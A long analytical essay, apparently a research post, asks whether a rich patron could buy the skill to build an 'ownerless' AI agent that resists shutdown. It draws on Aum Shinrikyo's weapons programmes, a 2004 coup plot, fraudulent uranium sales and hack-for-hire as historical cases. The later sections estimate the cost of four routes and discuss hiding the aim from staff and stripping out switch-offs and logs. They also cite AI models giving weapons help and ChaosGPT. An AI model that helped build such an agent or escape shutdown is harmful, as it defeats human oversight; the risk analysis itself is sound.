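Estimates of the cult's wealth vary by a factor of three. The Senate staff reported a Japanese government figure of more than 100 billion yen, then about $1 billion, while the glossary printed with Bleek's review gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion. The fortune is hard to value partly because much of it was land, businesses and property that members had signed over, and nobody ever had to sell it all at once. The cult also had plenty of ready money, and police reportedly found $7 million in cash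 and ten kilograms of gold in one building. Bleek makes the more useful observation that the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it evidently did.

It also had educated members. The Senate staff listed a physicist, a heart specialist, an organic chemist and a former engineer at Japan's space agency among them. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had then done doctoral work in virology. Masami Tsuchiya, the leading chemist, had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba.

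Most of what outsiders know about how these programmes were run comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, who interviewed Aum's former leaders, some of them on death row. The team published its findings as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) and corrected them in a second edition, published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Endo refused to talk to the team, so its account of the biological programme relies on his colleagues' memories.

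### One programme killed and the other didn't

Aum tried to use biological agents about half a dozen times between 1990 and 1995 and, as far as anyone can tell, harmed nobody. The police didn't notice the first attacks. Members who accidentally exposed themselves to the agents the cult had produced reported no ill effects.

The chemical programme produced sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 members released it near the homes of judges in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, where 13 people died and thousands sought treatment.

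The chemical and biological programmes are about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, because they had the same leader, the same funds and the same need to hide, and only the chemical one worked. Luck accounts for some of the difference, since Tsuchiya was an unusually able chemist and Endo was a weak bacteriologist. Danzig and colleagues think more general causes mattered too, and two of these apply well beyond weapons. The first is that Tsuchiya could learn most of his work from published papers, whereas Endo's work required experience he didn't have. The second is that the chemists could quickly test whether they had made what they intended, while the biologists never really found out what they had, and later researchers haven't found out either.

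Analysts disagree about how successful the chemical programme was. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), considers it a failure because an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars and its own scientists killed only 13 people in a crowded underground railway. Danzig and colleagues think this underrates the cult, which had destroyed its purer stock some months earlier for fear of discovery and prepared the subway attack in two days because a police raid was coming. Their view of the cult's capability seems stronger, though Bergen is right that its money bought remarkably little.

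Asahara wanted sarin by the tonne, and about 100 Aum members worked on a plant to make it. They built it so hastily that bad welds leaked, and it had a serious accident in July 1994. The first edition of the Danzig study concluded that the plant had produced a small amount of sarin. The second edition withdrew that conclusion and attributed all the cult's sarin to laboratory work, which means the plant contributed nothing to the killings, though it was the most expensive thing Aum built for its chemical programme.

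### What the money couldn't fix

Endo lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice. Danzig and colleagues compare working with living organisms to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, where reading helps only up to a point. Danzig told Global Security Newswire that such work takes a "hands-on feel" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A trained chemist has a better chance of following a recipe, partly because the training covers similar work.

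Governments have faced the same obstacle. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that collecting the right information and experts did not guarantee a weapon. Her book of the same name, which draws on interviews with scientists from both programmes, argues that such projects rarely meet their sponsors' expectations, however large the investment. If that is true of superpowers with legal laboratories, the oddness of cults explains less of Aum's failure than it first appears to.

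In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's own biodefence programme, had acted alone. Ivins had years of practice and a job that gave him access to anthrax, but no patron. On the FBI's account he killed five people, whereas Aum's biologists killed no one despite the group's fortune.

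AI may be lowering this barrier. Bergen cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, which asked 27 AI models about such weapons. Fifteen supplied information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers regarded as real assistance. Endo had no experienced colleague to help him work out why an attempt had gone wrong. A model that can discuss such failures provides some of that help, though written advice is still no substitute for practice.

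In the autumn of 1994, Aum tried to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers to rescue its plant, but failed. One of its senior men, Kiyohide Hayakawa, travelled to Russia eight times that year, reportedly with a budget of $15 million for a nuclear weapon, and never got one. The cult had no such trouble buying things that had ordinary sellers. It bought a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and its computer business imported huge quantities of parts from Taiwan. It also tried burglary. In one attempt to steal laser research from the electronics company NEC, the suspected burglar left his portable computer at the scene.

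Aum filled most posts with people it already trusted, whereas a company could have advertised for a specialist. It needed a bacteriologist, and the nearest match among its loyal members was Endo, a virologist. His rank came mainly from his religious standing and fundraising, and much less from his scientific work. Because he ranked high, his programme survived repeated failures. Tsuchiya, who had the skill to do the technical work, had almost no authority, and his superiors regarded him as a quiet junior.

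This arrangement also made mistakes hard to find. When an attack failed, Endo blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria. An outside expert might have settled the matter in about a week, but the cult couldn't consult one. Secrecy also kept it from using ordinary scientific suppliers, because the police might trace a purchase back to it after an attack. The cult built much of its own equipment to stay hidden, to save money, and because it believed in doing everything itself, but the equipment was bad.

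The journalist Shoko Egawa, who covered the cult before most people had heard of it, told The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003) that the crimes came from Asahara's impulses, not from a concerted bid for power. One of his lieutenants, Yoshihiro Inoue, had testified that there was a plan to take over the world. Egawa's version fits the weapons programmes better. The cult dropped its biological programme in 1990 when it feared a raid, and Bleek attributes the programme's revival in 1992 to Asahara's whims, since no outside event explains it. The cult resumed work with a different organism, then went back to the first one, and each change wasted most of what the staff had learned. Meanwhile, members searched the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. A 2016 article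 on the cult's engineering, *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, likewise blames unchecked fantasy and capricious leadership, as well as limits imposed by the cult's ideology.

The biological failure has so many possible explanations that it is hard to say which ones mattered. Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed even if it had overcome any one of the obstacles, because another would have stopped it. So the case can't show that tacit knowledge alone was decisive, although people often cite it as evidence of that. A calmer leader with the same virologist might also have failed, or might have noticed early on that he needed someone else.

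Danzig and colleagues were struck by how persistent the cult was. Its members poisoned themselves, botched attacks and redesigned their equipment, and eventually made a working nerve agent. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and one of the study's main informants, believed that mass production was only a few years away. Money couldn't supply the skill, but it seems to have helped by paying for years of trial and error. The chemists could learn from each attempt because they could tell how it had gone, while the biologists made nearly as many attempts and learned much less.

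### Workers who didn't know

Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and many more people helped without taking part in any violence. Bleek thinks the ordinary members who staffed the production sites often didn't know what they were producing, and the Senate staff believed that tens of thousands of followers were innocent devotees. Danzig and colleagues describe the members as slightly less innocent. They say most of those outside the leadership knew only part of what was happening, and some accepted a cover story. Asahara had told them that enemies were going to attack the cult with such weapons, so preparing for a gas attack seemed sensible.

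A project can therefore use far more labour than its conspirators could supply, provided that someone in the inner circle can divide up the work and combine the results. Aum had such people for the chemistry. Its money equipped Tsuchiya's laboratory, but he came to the cult through religious conversion. The Senate staff did repeat a report that he had joined for its research facilities, which were better than his university's. But according to the Danzig study, he had an out-of-body experience during a yoga session in front of Asahara's photograph. When he stopped attending university, his parents locked him in at home, and he escaped back to the cult.

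### Goods the buyer can't judge

In February 2001 a Sudanese defector from al-Qaeda, Jamal al-Fadl, told a New York court about the group's attempt to buy uranium in Khartoum in about 1993. A Sudanese officer who had served in a previous government was selling it for $1.5 million. Al-Fadl saw a metal cylinder two or three feet long, with writing on it that suggested it came from South Africa. He received $10,000 for his help as a go-between and never learned for certain how the deal ended. The 9/11 Commission's final report concluded that al-Qaeda apparently bought the cylinder and then discovered it was bogus. Bergen thinks al-Qaeda very likely acquired radioactive waste, although bin Laden later boasted of having the real thing.

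Al-Fadl was a poor choice to send. He was not a physicist, and he was stealing from his employer. He had taken about $110,000 from bin Laden's businesses by the time he went to the Americans.

The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains why a purchase like this tends to go badly. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, and in the worst case only bad cars are left. Legal markets reduce this problem through guarantees, independent inspection, sellers' reputations and the courts. Someone buying uranium for a bomb has almost none of these protections. A cheated buyer can't sue, a real expert who is shown a sample becomes a witness, and some of the apparent sellers are police officers.

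The trade in "red mercury" has no honest sellers, because the substance doesn't exist. Since about the late 1980s, swindlers have sold it as a short cut to a nuclear weapon, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars a kilogram. The samples that authorities seized turned out to be ordinary mercury, dyes and various powders. The trade has continued even so. In *The Doomsday Scam* (2015), the journalist C. J. Chivers described how the Islamic State asked a smuggler in Syria to find some, decades after scientists had dismissed it. The secrecy around real nuclear weapons helps the swindlers, because a buyer who hears that red mercury is a myth can take the denial as proof that governments are hiding it.

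The Islamic State had more resources than any private patron. At its height it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it produced only crude chemical weapons. Wealth may even make the fraud problem worse, since word spreads that a rich and ignorant buyer is looking. The patron's best protection is a trustworthy expert, but a patron who can't judge uranium probably can't tell which experts to trust.

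### Secrecy against control

A patron who hires a competent person still has to get that person to do the job, which is an example of the principal-agent problem. *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, examines how this problem affects violent groups. Leaders and their subordinates often want different things. Some subordinates pocket money, and others want more violence than the leaders think useful. An ordinary employer deals with this through reports, accounts and supervision. A clandestine group can do the same, but tighter control usually makes it less secure, because the police may find the reports and each meeting connects people who would be safer as strangers.

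Shapiro's evidence includes the surprisingly large amount of paperwork these groups produced. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a cell in Yemen to complain that its accounts lacked dates and were vague about what it had bought. He needed accounts to know whether the money was going where he wanted, but the paperwork left a trail, which was risky for a fugitive and is why the letter can be read today.

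Aum mostly chose security. It kept the sensitive work within its leadership, which protected the secret for years but, Danzig and colleagues argue, left the programmes short of skill. It controlled members through faith and fear. They believed that Asahara was a saviour, the cult killed some who wanted to leave, and those who had taken part in one crime had a strong reason to keep quiet about later ones. This did not always work. Kazuaki Okazaki, who had helped to murder a lawyer who opposed the cult, ran off in 1990 with $1.5 million and then demanded part of it in return for his silence.

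A lone billionaire with hired staff would be in a weaker position than Asahara. The billionaire could pay far more, but an employee who knows something damaging can ask for even more money or go to the police, and the billionaire can't enforce a confidentiality agreement without telling a court what it covers.

### Competent men, and a plan that leaked

The sponsors of a privately financed coup attempt in 2004 could this time hire people who knew the job, so the case helps to separate the problem of secrecy from the problem of skill. The target was Teodoro Obiang, president of Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich West African state. The organiser was Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer who had worked with Executive Outcomes, a private military company that had won battles for Angola's government in the 1990s. He recruited several dozen veterans of the South African army, many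 from the same battalion. Private investors put up the money, reportedly a few million dollars. Most of them seem to have hoped for a share of the oil, so they fail the spending test for wealthy ideologues, but they faced the same hiring problem.

On 7 March 2004 Zimbabwean police arrested Mann and about 70 other men at Harare airport, where their Boeing 727 had landed to collect weapons. Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party shortly afterwards. Mann spent more than five years in prison in the two countries before Obiang pardoned him. Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty in South Africa in 2005 to breaking the country's anti-mercenary law by providing money for a helicopter.

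The plan had been leaking for months, and according to Adam Roberts's *The Wonga Coup* (2006), much of southern Africa's security trade had heard about it. Johann Smith, a security consultant who knew many of the veterans, wrote reports on it in December 2003 and January 2004. The reports reached officials abroad, and the British foreign secretary later confirmed that his department had received a warning at the end of January. South African intelligence also heard about the plan and alerted Zimbabwe. An earlier attempt in February had failed because of transport problems, which gave the rumours a few more weeks to spread.

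Many of the men in the plane said they thought they were going to guard mines in Congo. If so, the organisers had kept their foot soldiers ignorant, much as Aum had, but this didn't protect the plot. Too many other people had to know something, including investors, pilots, arms dealers and the experienced men whom Mann approached first. He could find good soldiers quickly because they belonged to a small community where everyone knew who was reliable, but people in such a community also know who is recruiting.

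The arrests came before anyone had to fire a shot, so a shortage of military skill can't explain the arrests. But the leak may not be the only reason the coup failed. Nobody knows how a few dozen men would have fared in the capital, and plots that leak less may never reach the newspapers.

### Skill that private clients do buy

Commercial hacking is the best evidence that rich outsiders can buy illicit skill. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *Dark Basin*, which linked BellTroX, a small Indian company, to attacks on thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. The targets included journalists, environmental campaigners and investment firms. Two years later Reuters reported that Indian hackers had tried to obtain documents in at least 35 lawsuits, usually on behalf of one of the parties. Aviram Azari, an Israeli private detective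 who arranged such work, received more than $4.8 million from his clients over about five years. A US court sentenced him to 80 months in prison in 2023, but none of his clients were tried in the case.

Most of these clients knew nothing about hacking and didn't need to. A client who pays for someone's emails can check the result by reading them, and stops paying if they don't arrive. Suppliers compete for repeat business, and a detective or law firm often acts as an intermediary, which helps the client navigate the market and provides some deniability.

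The cheap end of the market is less impressive. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and approached 27 services that offered to break into email accounts. Only five made any attempt on the decoy accounts. The others never answered, declined the job or were frauds. Buyers therefore faced Akerlof's problem of telling good sellers from bad, but the researchers could largely solve it by watching the accounts, and a real customer could easily have done the same.

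The skill on sale was also fairly ordinary. Most of these attacks worked by tricking people into giving up their passwords, which many hackers know how to do. The most capable intrusion companies sell mainly to governments. So hack-for-hire shows that private money can buy a common illicit skill, but it doesn't show that it can buy a rare one.

### When money is enough

Taken together, these cases suggest three conditions under which a patron can buy skill.

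1. **There is a working market.** Enough people have the skill and will sell it that a buyer can compare them and replace those who disappoint.
2. **The buyer can check the result.** A test that a non-expert can run or understand protects against fraud, and it also shows honest staff what to fix.
3. **The work needs little secrecy.** The buyer can then advertise, take references, ask for second opinions and go to court.

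| Case | Working market | Could the buyer check the result? | Need for secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's helicopter | Yes | Yes | Low | Delivered |
| Hack-for-hire | Yes | Yes | Moderate | Often works |
| 2004 coup attempt | Yes | Partly, from the men's records | High | Leaked, then arrests |
| Aum's chemical programme | No | Yes | High | Two attacks killed 21 people |
| Aum's biological programme | No | Hardly | High | No known casualties |
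| Al-Qaeda's uranium | Apparently only swindlers | No | High | A fake |

Six cases chosen because they are well documented can't prove a rule, and the entries involve some judgement. Aum's chemical programme fits poorly, because it met only the second condition and still killed people. This is probably because the conditions concern buying skill, and Aum didn't have to buy its chemist's. A group with a creed can get skilled people this way if it is large enough to attract a few by chance, but a patron who works alone has far fewer chances.

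The second and third conditions also conflict. The most reliable way to check difficult work is to show it to an independent expert, but each expert who sees it might talk. Hack-for-hire clients avoid this problem because they can judge the product themselves. For a patron who can't, the amount of secrecy required matters a lot, and that depends largely on whether the work looks criminal to the people doing it. Mann had to give his recruits a cover story about mines in Congo because a coup has no lawful version. Where most of the work has an innocent use, a patron can hire openly, have outsiders test the results, and keep only the final purpose secret.

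## Whether money can buy the skill to build an AI agent

The skill to build an AI agent is much easier to buy than the skill to make a nerve agent. Companies advertise for people who have it, universities teach it, and much of the software is free. A patron could found a laboratory and train a new model, hire a small team to adapt an open-weight model, fund someone who already has the skill and the conviction, or leave the engineering to existing AI models. The most expensive of these options costs at least a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

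| Route | Cost | People | Time | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a lab and train a model | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars | Hundreds | About two years | Scarce researchers refuse or leave |
| Adapt an open-weight model | $5 million to $20 million | 5 to 20 | Six months to a year | A member of staff works out the aim and objects |
| Fund a skilled believer | Up to a few million dollars | One to three | Months, after a search of unknown length | The patron finds nobody, or backs the wrong person |
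| Leave the work to AI models | Thousands of dollars to perhaps a million | The patron and perhaps a helper | Weeks to months | Nobody involved can tell whether the result is sound |

These are rough estimates, and they leave out whatever the patron sets aside for the agent's upkeep.

### The most that open hiring has bought

Rich people who hire openly for a lawful purpose can advertise, offer shares and sue, so their results set an upper bound on what a wealthy ideologue could expect. Elon Musk registered the AI company xAI in March 2023 and introduced it that July with eleven co-founders, most of whom had worked at leading AI labs. It released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. In 2024 it raised about $12 billion and installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, then doubled the number. It released Grok 3, a frontier model, in February 2025, just under two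 years after the company was registered. Grok 3 reached the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on blind votes by users.

That is very fast, and most of the money was spent on hardware. But Musk could also offer recruits shares in a company that investors already valued in the billions, and he had run large engineering projects before. Even so, half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026.

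Liang Wenfeng spent far less. He co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades shares using machine learning, and the fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. In 2023 he used the fund's money and hardware to set up DeepSeek, which took no outside investment in its early years. He hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. In 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been a problem for the company, but the chip embargo was a problem. DeepSeek released its V3 model that December and R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's best public one, in January 2025.

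DeepSeek is the closest thing to a precedent for a single patron with no investors to satisfy, though it is an ordinary lawful company and only its method of funding is comparable. But Liang could tell good work from bad, which al-Qaeda's man in Khartoum could not. He had trained as an engineer, his fund had run large computing clusters for years, and his name is on some of DeepSeek's research papers. DeepSeek also published its weights, so anyone who came later could use the results of that skill for free.

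Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered AI researchers very high pay in 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Several prominent OpenAI researchers moved to Meta within weeks. According to The New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million.

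That summer, Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the roughly 50 people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, mostly with offers of $200 million to $500 million, and that none had accepted. Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, reportedly declined a package that might have reached $1.5 billion. Meta disputed that description, and Tulloch joined the company in October.

By late 2026 Meta had a respectable model to show for this, but it did not have the lead. The new laboratory's first release, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was competitive with the best models without beating them overall. Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the highest-scoring public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the best American open-weight model came from Amazon. Two years earlier, Meta had held a strong position in open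 weights with Llama 3.1.

Most of the people Meta wanted were evidently willing to move for enough money, and a patron who needed a few of them for a lawful project could probably hire them. It is harder to say what a secret or harmful project would have to pay. Some researchers turned down more money than they could ever spend because they preferred their existing work, and a larger sum seems unlikely to persuade them to do work they find repugnant.

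### What a training run costs

The computing needed to train a strong new model costs less than many people assume. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published data on how the company's Claude models had improved. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, though a commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded it.

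Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies rent out, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. A well-run training job might get useful work from 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. The sum is then:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $140 million.

Two dollars an hour is now too low an estimate for renting an H100. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Those prices raise the cost to about $190 million and $245 million, respectively.

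DeepSeek's figures for V3 provide a check on the assumed speed. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the larger run would cost about a fifth more.

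DeepSeek priced those chip-hours at $5.6 million, and newspapers widely repeated this as the cost of matching the American labs. DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The $190 million figure excludes them too. A lab tries many ideas at small scale before it commits to a large run, and some of the large runs also fail. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research computing in the previous year had gone to such work rather than to the final training of models it released.

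The lab must also collect, clean and sometimes license its data, and pay people to write and grade examples. It must pay its researchers too, and at the rates Meta paid, one recruit could cost more than the entire training run.

A $190 million run would be about two per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts at nearly $10 billion. This comparison exaggerates the cost of research, because much of that spending must go on serving customers. But Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, when it had far fewer customers.

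A newcomer would probably need more than 10²⁶ operations to get the same result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, the low number partly reflects skill that Anthropic has built up and doesn't publish, which a patron wouldn't get by renting the same chips.

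Even the chips may be hard to get. Sixty-nine million chip-hours is 25,000 chips running for almost four months, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. Nobody rents on that scale anonymously. A multibillionaire could pay for all of this, as Musk did, but someone who wants an ownerless agent would have little reason to, since other companies have already trained suitable models and given them away.

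### Starting from a published model

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best proprietary ones available to the public. Raschka measured the lag by finding when a proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. A Claude model had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 177 days behind. Labs may have had private models that good sooner, so the true lag is probably longer.

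Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can finish. Customers have also begun to use these models for important work, which is useful evidence because a model can score well on benchmarks and still be poor at real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), judged in August that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rise in revenue. By contrast, they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

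Being a few months behind the leading developers would hurt a patron less than it would hurt a company that sells access to its model, because the patron only needs an agent competent enough to keep itself running. However, whoever tries to shut the agent down may have a newer model.

Adapting a published model means training it a little further and connecting it to the tools it will use. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which suggests that the extra training can be cheap. A much less efficient patron who rented 1,000 chips for a month at $2.74 an hour each would spend about $2 million. Ten engineers at $500,000 each for a year would add $5 million. The total of about $7 million is 0.7 per cent of a billion-dollar fortune. On RAND's scale of operations, the project would have the headcount of a criminal gang (OC3) and most of the budget of a state-sponsored group (OC4).

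The second route also does well on two of the three conditions for buying skill that emerged from the weapons cases. The skill has a working market, because thousands of businesses now want agents that work for hours without supervision, and a patron can replace an engineer who disappoints. The buyer can check most of the results too. Someone who can't read code can give the agent a week's ordinary tasks and see how many it finishes, or pay another firm to test it.

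The ability to keep running when companies and governments try to stop it would make an agent ownerless, but nobody can be sure that an agent has this ability, because any test its owner can end is too mild. Engineers can test how the agent copes with a failed server, but not how it copes with a determined opponent who has studied it for six months. Like Aum's biologists, who never found out what they had made, the patron wouldn't know whether the agent could survive such an opponent.

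### What the aim does to the applicants

The third condition was that the work should need little secrecy, and a harmful aim changes who applies. Suppose 1,000 competent engineers learn that a patron wants to release an agent that nobody can stop, regardless of the harm it causes. If one in 200 is willing, the patron has five recruits. Twenty swindlers also hear of the offer, and all of them accept because they don't intend to do the work. Three more people accept and then tell the police. Although nearly everyone in the original market was competent, fewer than one in five of the patron's 28 candidates would be useful.

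The numbers are invented, but refusals would come mostly from honest people, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. The patron can screen out swindlers by testing their work, as customers of hired hackers do. Testing would not expose an informant, because an undercover officer with a computing degree can build a good agent and will sound at least as committed as the real believers.

The staff need not know the aim. Aum's production workers and many of the men on Simon Mann's plane apparently didn't know what they were part of. A cover story would be far easier to maintain for an AI agent, because businesses want agents that recover from crashes, manage a budget and work overnight unsupervised. An engineer could build each of those features for a patron without hearing anything suspicious.

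The patron also has little to hide if the declared aim sounds eccentric but not harmful. The developers behind Truth Terminal and Spore.fun publicly gave agents their own wallets and attracted fans for it. A patron who advertised for engineers to build "an independent AI" would lose some applicants and attract others. The adverse selection in the example is strongest when the patron has to admit that people may get hurt.

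Hiding the plan from the staff, however, also makes it harder to carry out. People who think they are building a business product will include the usual protections, such as spending limits, logs and a way to switch it off. Someone then has to remove these, and has to understand the whole system well enough not to break it. A patron who lacks that ability needs at least one engineer who knows the plan. Staff who don't know the plan also can't point out mistakes that matter only to the secret purpose. For example, if the agent depends on an account in the company's name, nobody on the team will see that as a fault, because a normal customer would want it.

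Hiding the plan from most of the staff would therefore reduce the number of people who must know about it from about ten to one or two. If each person who knew had a 5 per cent chance of talking during the year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 40 per cent with ten people and 10 per cent with two. The last step, giving up control of the agent, needs hardly any skill, and the patron could do it alone.

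### Paying someone who already believes

A patron who needs only one engineer who knows the plan might do better to look for that person first. Most of the historical patrons did this, as the Secret Six did with John Brown. In a lawful example from AI, Stability AI paid for the computing behind an image model that university researchers had largely designed.

Conviction reduces the principal-agent problem. A believer will work for ordinary pay, doesn't need watching and has no wish to sell the story. The Meta episode supports this, because if some researchers will give up hundreds of millions of dollars for a project they care about, a patron with the right project could hire such people cheaply. The usual drawback is that believers follow their own plans, as Brown did, and ignore the sponsor's. For most patrons this would be a serious loss of control, but it matters less to a patron who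 intends to give up control of the agent anyway.

The patron mainly lacks a way to find someone able and willing to build the agent. That person would need engineering ability, a willingness to accept grave harm or the end of human control, and enough steadiness to finish. Nobody has counted the people who have all three, and those who talk about it most in public may be the least able to do it. A lone patron can't recruit from a congregation as Aum did, although the internet makes searching easier and far more people can write code than make nerve agents.

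A skilled believer may not need the patron either. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 model work through a chain of tasks, named it ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, posted hostile messages on Twitter and achieved nothing else. It isn't clear whether the user was serious. The attempt cost almost nothing and took very little skill, and it failed because the model was too weak. Models have improved enormously since then, so that failure is weak evidence of what a similar attempt would do now.

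### Leaving the work to AI models

In the fourth route, the patron needs at most one engineer, because AI models write the code, run the tests and repair what breaks. If this works, it removes the two obstacles that stopped most of the weapons buyers. First, the patron no longer has to acquire tacit knowledge, because the model does the work itself. Aum's virologist, by contrast, would still have had to do the lab work himself even if a model had advised him. Second, the patron has at most one employee who could cheat him or go to the police. If the patron has downloaded the model, no host company can close his account either.

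METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert would take to do it. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could finish software tasks of about 12 hours roughly half the time, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty about the human times could shift the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the rate of growth.

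Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given task length about four months after proprietary ones, so a patron could probably have downloaded something like Opus 4.6 by the summer of 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the extra training used to adapt a model. Those who worked with the newer Claude Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. Amazon's Ergo now matches Fable 5's score on the Artificial Analysis index. However, the trial measured help for researchers and doesn't show what a patron with no training could do with the same model.

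Models do worse on work that a computer can't grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's staff had asked models to design new tests of AI, which is METR's own work, and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had still improved from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

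In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from benchmarks overstate, by factors of 33 and 41, the length of task that models reliably complete there. This is a good reason to distrust the projections but a weaker reason to think this patron would fail, because much of the work inside those companies is cutting-edge research, while adapting a published model is mostly routine.

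Whether the patron can spot failures matters more than the exact task length. A project that would take a human expert 1,000 hours could be split into about 83 pieces of 12 hours each. A model that succeeds at each piece half the time has no realistic chance of getting all 83 right at the first attempt. If the patron can spot each failure and have the model try again, the whole project takes about 167 attempts on average. If the patron can't spot failures, even a model that gets nine pieces in ten right would produce a faultless project only about once in 6,000 tries. Real projects are less tidy, since some faults do no harm and the model fails at some pieces every time, but the difference between the two cases is still very large.

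Most of the work of building an agent belongs to the first case, because it's easy to see whether a program runs or a payment arrives. The lesson of the weapons cases hardly applies to this work under the fourth route, since a patron with no technical background can now get routine engineering done for a few thousand dollars and keep it secret. The second case covers judgements about what could go wrong after release, where a mistake may not show for months. Models are still weak at these judgements, and a patron without training can't tell a sound plan from one that only seems sound. Al-Qaeda's buyer had the same trouble with his cylinder, but here a patron can be misled without anyone cheating him, because a model can mistakenly report that everything works.

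The fourth route on its own would therefore most likely produce an agent that runs well for a while and then stops because of an ordinary problem that an engineer would have foreseen. But a failed attempt costs so little that a patron could make dozens, and a single competent believer could catch many of the mistakes. For a few hundred thousand dollars, one engineer working with good models could probably do most of what the ten-person team would have done. A well-paid engineer could save that much without a patron.

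## How long a patron's money can keep an ownerless agent running

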